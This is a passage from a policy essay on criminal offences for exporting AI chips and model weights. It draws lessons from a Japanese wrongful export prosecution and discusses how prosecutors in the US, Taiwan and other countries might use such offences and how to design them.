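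In March 2020, Tokyo police arrested the company's president, Masaaki Okawara, and two colleagues, Junji Shimada and Shizuo Aishima. Prosecutors charged the three men and the company with illegal export. While Aishima was in detention, doctors found that he had stomach cancer. He died in February 2021, aged 72. Prosecutors withdrew the charges in July 2021.

Okawara, Shimada, Aishima's family and the company sued. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Tokyo District Court ordered the national and Tokyo governments to pay damages. The Tokyo High Court upheld that decision in May 2025 and set the total at about ¥166 million ($1.15 million). Police officers who had worked on the case had testified for the plaintiffs.

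The High Court faulted both the police and the prosecutors, according to The Nation Thailand's *High Court orders Japan, Tokyo Govts to compensate over probe* (2025). It found that the police interpretation of the rule "lacked rationality". The industry ministry had told the police to reconsider that interpretation, but they arrested the men without investigating further. An interrogator deceived Shimada into signing a statement. The court also held the indictment illegal, because a normal investigation could have shown prosecutors that the dryer was not covered. Both governments decided not to appeal, and the police and prosecutors apologised, The Japan Times reported.

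The mistake happened because the definition left room for interpretation and investigators ignored the ministry responsible for it. A narrow offence did not cause it, since the charge was an ordinary export-control offence. Such a mistake is less likely with AI chips, because an engineer can calculate a chip's score from its data sheet. But the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act also cover products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to listed ones, which brings back some uncertainty. Hawley's wording, "could be used to contribute to" AI, is much looser than the Japanese rule.

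### Where prosecutors would use new offences

American prosecutors would probably charge a dedicated AI chip offence alongside the offences they already use. They rarely lack a suitable charge now, since most defendants so far have faced an ECRA count. The tracking duties would lead mainly to administrative penalties, with an occasional prosecution of a company that hid missing chips.

A new chip offence is most likely to be used in Taiwan. Under the planned law, prosecutors in a case like the one in Keelung could rely on customs records and the lack of a permit, without proving that the sale had harmed Nvidia or Super Micro. Taiwan also has its own list of risky foreign buyers, and deals with them face scrutiny whatever the goods are, according to Law.asia. A criminal penalty for knowingly supplying a listed buyer without permission would still apply as chips improved.

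If Singapore adopted its own chip controls, it could use a licensing offence against open sales that its fraud law does not cover. Malaysia already has a permit rule, so a new offence would add less there. Britain and many EU countries would probably use a dedicated offence very rarely, since they seldom prosecute under their existing export laws.

Weights are different because trade secret law already covers most thefts of them in the United States. A new American offence would matter mainly when a company knowingly sold its own closed weights or approved an employee sending them abroad. Such cases would be few and hard to detect, though a single one could be serious enough to justify the law. Taiwan and South Korea could add weights to their lists of protected technologies, and prosecutors there would probably use those laws if a local developer complained of a theft, as TSMC did. An offence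 covering published weights would be the least likely to produce convictions, because developers could challenge it in the United States on free speech grounds.

### Features that would lead to more charges

Prosecutors are more likely to use an offence they can prove from records. For chips, that offence would be exporting them without a licence to a forbidden destination. Regulations would set the technical limits, and the licensing agency would classify the chips in writing before any arrest. The written classification would speed up simple cases and might have prevented the arrests in Japan, but the defence should still be able to challenge it in court.

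Congress could also require companies to count their chips regularly and report missing ones by a fixed deadline. A named manager would sign each report, and the law would explicitly ban tampering with location checks. A false report would then be a crime that prosecutors could prove without evidence from China. Congress could address the clearest weakness in American law by allowing a charge of knowing re-export for deliberate diversion abroad, while keeping the wilfulness requirement for honest mistakes about the rules.

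The best design for an offence covering model weights would apply only to closed models above a fixed computing threshold and require developers to keep records of training and transfers. BIS could publish the threshold as a single figure each year, so that developers and juries would know which models the law covered. The 2025 control left this uncertain.
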